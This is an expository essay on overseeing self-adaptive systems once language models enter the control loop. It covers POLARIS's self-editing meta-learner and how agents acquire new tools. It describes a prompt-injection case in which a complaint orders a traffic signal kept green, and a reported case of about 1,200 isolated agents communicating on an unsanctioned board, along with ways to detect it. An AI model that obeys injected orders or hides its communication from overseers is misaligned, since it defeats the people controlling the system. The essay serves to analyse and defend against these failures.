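Learning can also lead to outcomes that people have never considered. In *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) start from goals that people express by ranking groups of outcomes. For the sensor network, people might rank low data loss with moderate energy use above moderate data loss with low energy use. After 250 cycles of a simulation with 1,296 possible settings, interference produced outcomes that belonged to none of the original groups.

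The system kept sorting them into the old groups and made poor choices. Its average data loss was 38 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for an ideal version that had the right groups from the start. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined data loss and energy use, the system scored 0.58 and the ideal version 0.81. Before the change, both had scored about 0.84.

In the proposed remedy, the extra loop identifies the new groups and displays them, and a person ranks them along with the old ones. This is a good division of labour because the system identifies what has become possible and people decide what they prefer. But the display shows only data loss and energy use. If the new outcomes also delayed the data by an hour, the person would rank them without knowing about the delay.

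In both studies, Gheibi and Weyns let the system change what it has learned but not its software. The network can meet new conditions and produce new results, but it can still choose only from the settings that engineers gave it. This makes it much easier to control than a system that can acquire new kinds of action.

### Where language models enter the loop

Large language models could remove this restriction. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 219 papers to see where such models could be useful in the MAPE-K loop. The last column gives possible examples from traffic control.

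| Part of the loop | Possible uses | In traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Turn free text into structured data, detect anomalies, forecast | Read drivers' complaints alongside detector data |
| Analyse and plan | Propose changes, divide a problem among several models, learn from failed attempts | Draft a diversion after a water main bursts |
| Execute | Direct robots using images and instructions | Put out traffic cones |
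| Knowledge | Build models from written descriptions | Turn an engineer's notes on a junction into a model |

The initial search for the roadmap found 5,874 papers, but only three came from conferences on self-adaptive systems. The roadmap is therefore mostly an informed guess about how methods from other fields would apply to such systems. It also covers work only up to June 2024. Language models have improved a lot since, so its accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

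The benefits of language models for human interaction are plausible. People can state what they want in ordinary language, and one system in the review responds to a remark such as "I have back pain today" by raising the cost of tasks that involve that person. A language model could also interpret a cyclist's complaint about a five-minute wait, even if the traffic system had no term for cyclists. Other uses include explaining logs and decisions, dividing work between people and machines, and letting people correct a plan at intermediate steps.

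The review describes a language model that searched system logs for anomalies and explained what it found. Six experts, each with more than ten years' experience, rated the explanations 4.42 out of 5 on average for usefulness and readability. But the model's F1 score, which combines the share of real anomalies found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.41. If the two shares were equal, the model missed almost three in five anomalies, and almost three in five of its alarms were false. A newer model would probably detect more, but an operator still couldn't judge its accuracy from how well it writes.

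Li and colleagues also describe what becomes harder to check. A model may give different answers to the same question, and in one study of six models this happened even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Models can also make false statements. At design time a person can check their output before anyone uses it, but at runtime there may be nobody to do so. When several models work together, people may not be able to read the messages that work best between them.

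Language models also create a new way to manipulate a system. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026) points out that these models can disregard their instructions and don't seem to separate instructions clearly from other content. For example, someone could send the traffic department a complaint that included an order to keep a side street's light green. A checker with fixed limits would still reject a plan with four green lights, but it would accept one that favoured the side street within those limits.

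The biggest change would come from what Li and colleagues call self-evolution, in which a language model could search online for new tools when a system's existing ones were inadequate, read their documentation and add them to the available options. Alglave distinguishes "bounded" agents, whose tools and permissions engineers fix in advance, from "governable adaptive" ones, which may extend theirs under explicit rules. She considers bounded agents hard to control with current technology and expects adaptive ones to be harder still. Engineers could no longer check every action beforehand, so they would have to control how the system acquires new actions. For example, a traffic system might be free to add new sources of data but need a person's approval for any tool that can switch a signal.

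### A controller that rewrites its own instructions

*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a more limited form of self-change. In the POLARIS controller, a language model plans adaptations using records of past events and a model that predicts the effects of possible actions. A simple rule-based component handles emergencies, and a verifier checks each proposed action. A second language model, the meta-learner, periodically reviews what has happened and edits the planner's written instructions. For example, if the emergency component keeps stepping in when the servers reach 80 per cent of capacity, the meta-learner can lower the planner's warning level from 90 to 80 per cent.

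The main test used a simulated website with up to three servers. The controller could add or remove servers and decide how often to show optional content, which is valuable but slows the site down.

| Controller | Total score | Late responses | Responses with optional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CobRA, an older method | 5,378 | 3.3% | 89% |
| PLA, an older method | 5,306 | 0.6% | 69% |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 5,445 | 6.2% | 95% |
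| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 5,294 | 6.0% | 94% |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash, no meta-learner | 3,904 | 18.2% | 89% |

The best version of POLARIS scored 1.3 per cent higher than the best older method, but almost twice as many of its responses were late. Pandey and colleagues write that it reduced late responses compared with the older methods, but in their own figures it did so only against the two simplest of the six. With two of the four language models they tried, POLARIS scored lower than both CobRA and PLA. The experiment shows that a language model can run such a system about as well as specialised methods, without the detailed mathematical modelling they require, but it is weak evidence that the language model does better.

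The meta-learner made a much larger difference. Without it, late responses tripled and the score fell by about a quarter. It contributed the most to performance, and it was also the part that changed the controller's behaviour after engineers had set it up.

The verifier in this experiment checked only fixed limits, such as the maximum of three servers. Pandey and colleagues mention stronger checks, for instance a monitor that detects when the controller keeps switching back and forth, but did not use them here. The instructions that the meta-learner edits also include performance targets, such as a response time of half a second. Unless engineers protect these targets, an edit could change the system's goals as well as its methods.

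Because the instructions are in English, engineers can at least read each edit. They could let the meta-learner adjust warning levels freely but require approval for any change to a target. They could also replay recorded traffic with the new instructions before using them, because a sentence that is clear to an engineer may still affect the planner in unexpected ways.

### Agents that made contact

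Engineers assigned the agents in POLARIS their roles, but a large group of agents may organise itself in ways that nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how roughly 1,200 AI agents that should have had no contact with one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

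Some organic computing designs could in principle have revealed the agents' messages, although this is an inference from how the designs work, not a METR finding. The most direct is Tomforde, Kantert and Sick's method, which monitors who sends messages to whom, and when, without needing to know what the messages mean. Isolated agents normally send each other no messages, so even a simple count would have been enough. But the observer would have had to cover the channel the agents used, and would have detected nothing if it watched only the approved channels.

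Looking for mutual influences avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the channel. If one agent's actions regularly depend on what another did shortly before, the two are probably not isolated. This is hard to do at scale because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Agents with similar tasks may also behave alike without any contact. An observer could narrow the search by looking for sudden changes in many agents at once, then have a person examine a few of those agents closely. Self-explanation would have been less reliable here, since an agent could describe its own task correctly without mentioning the others.
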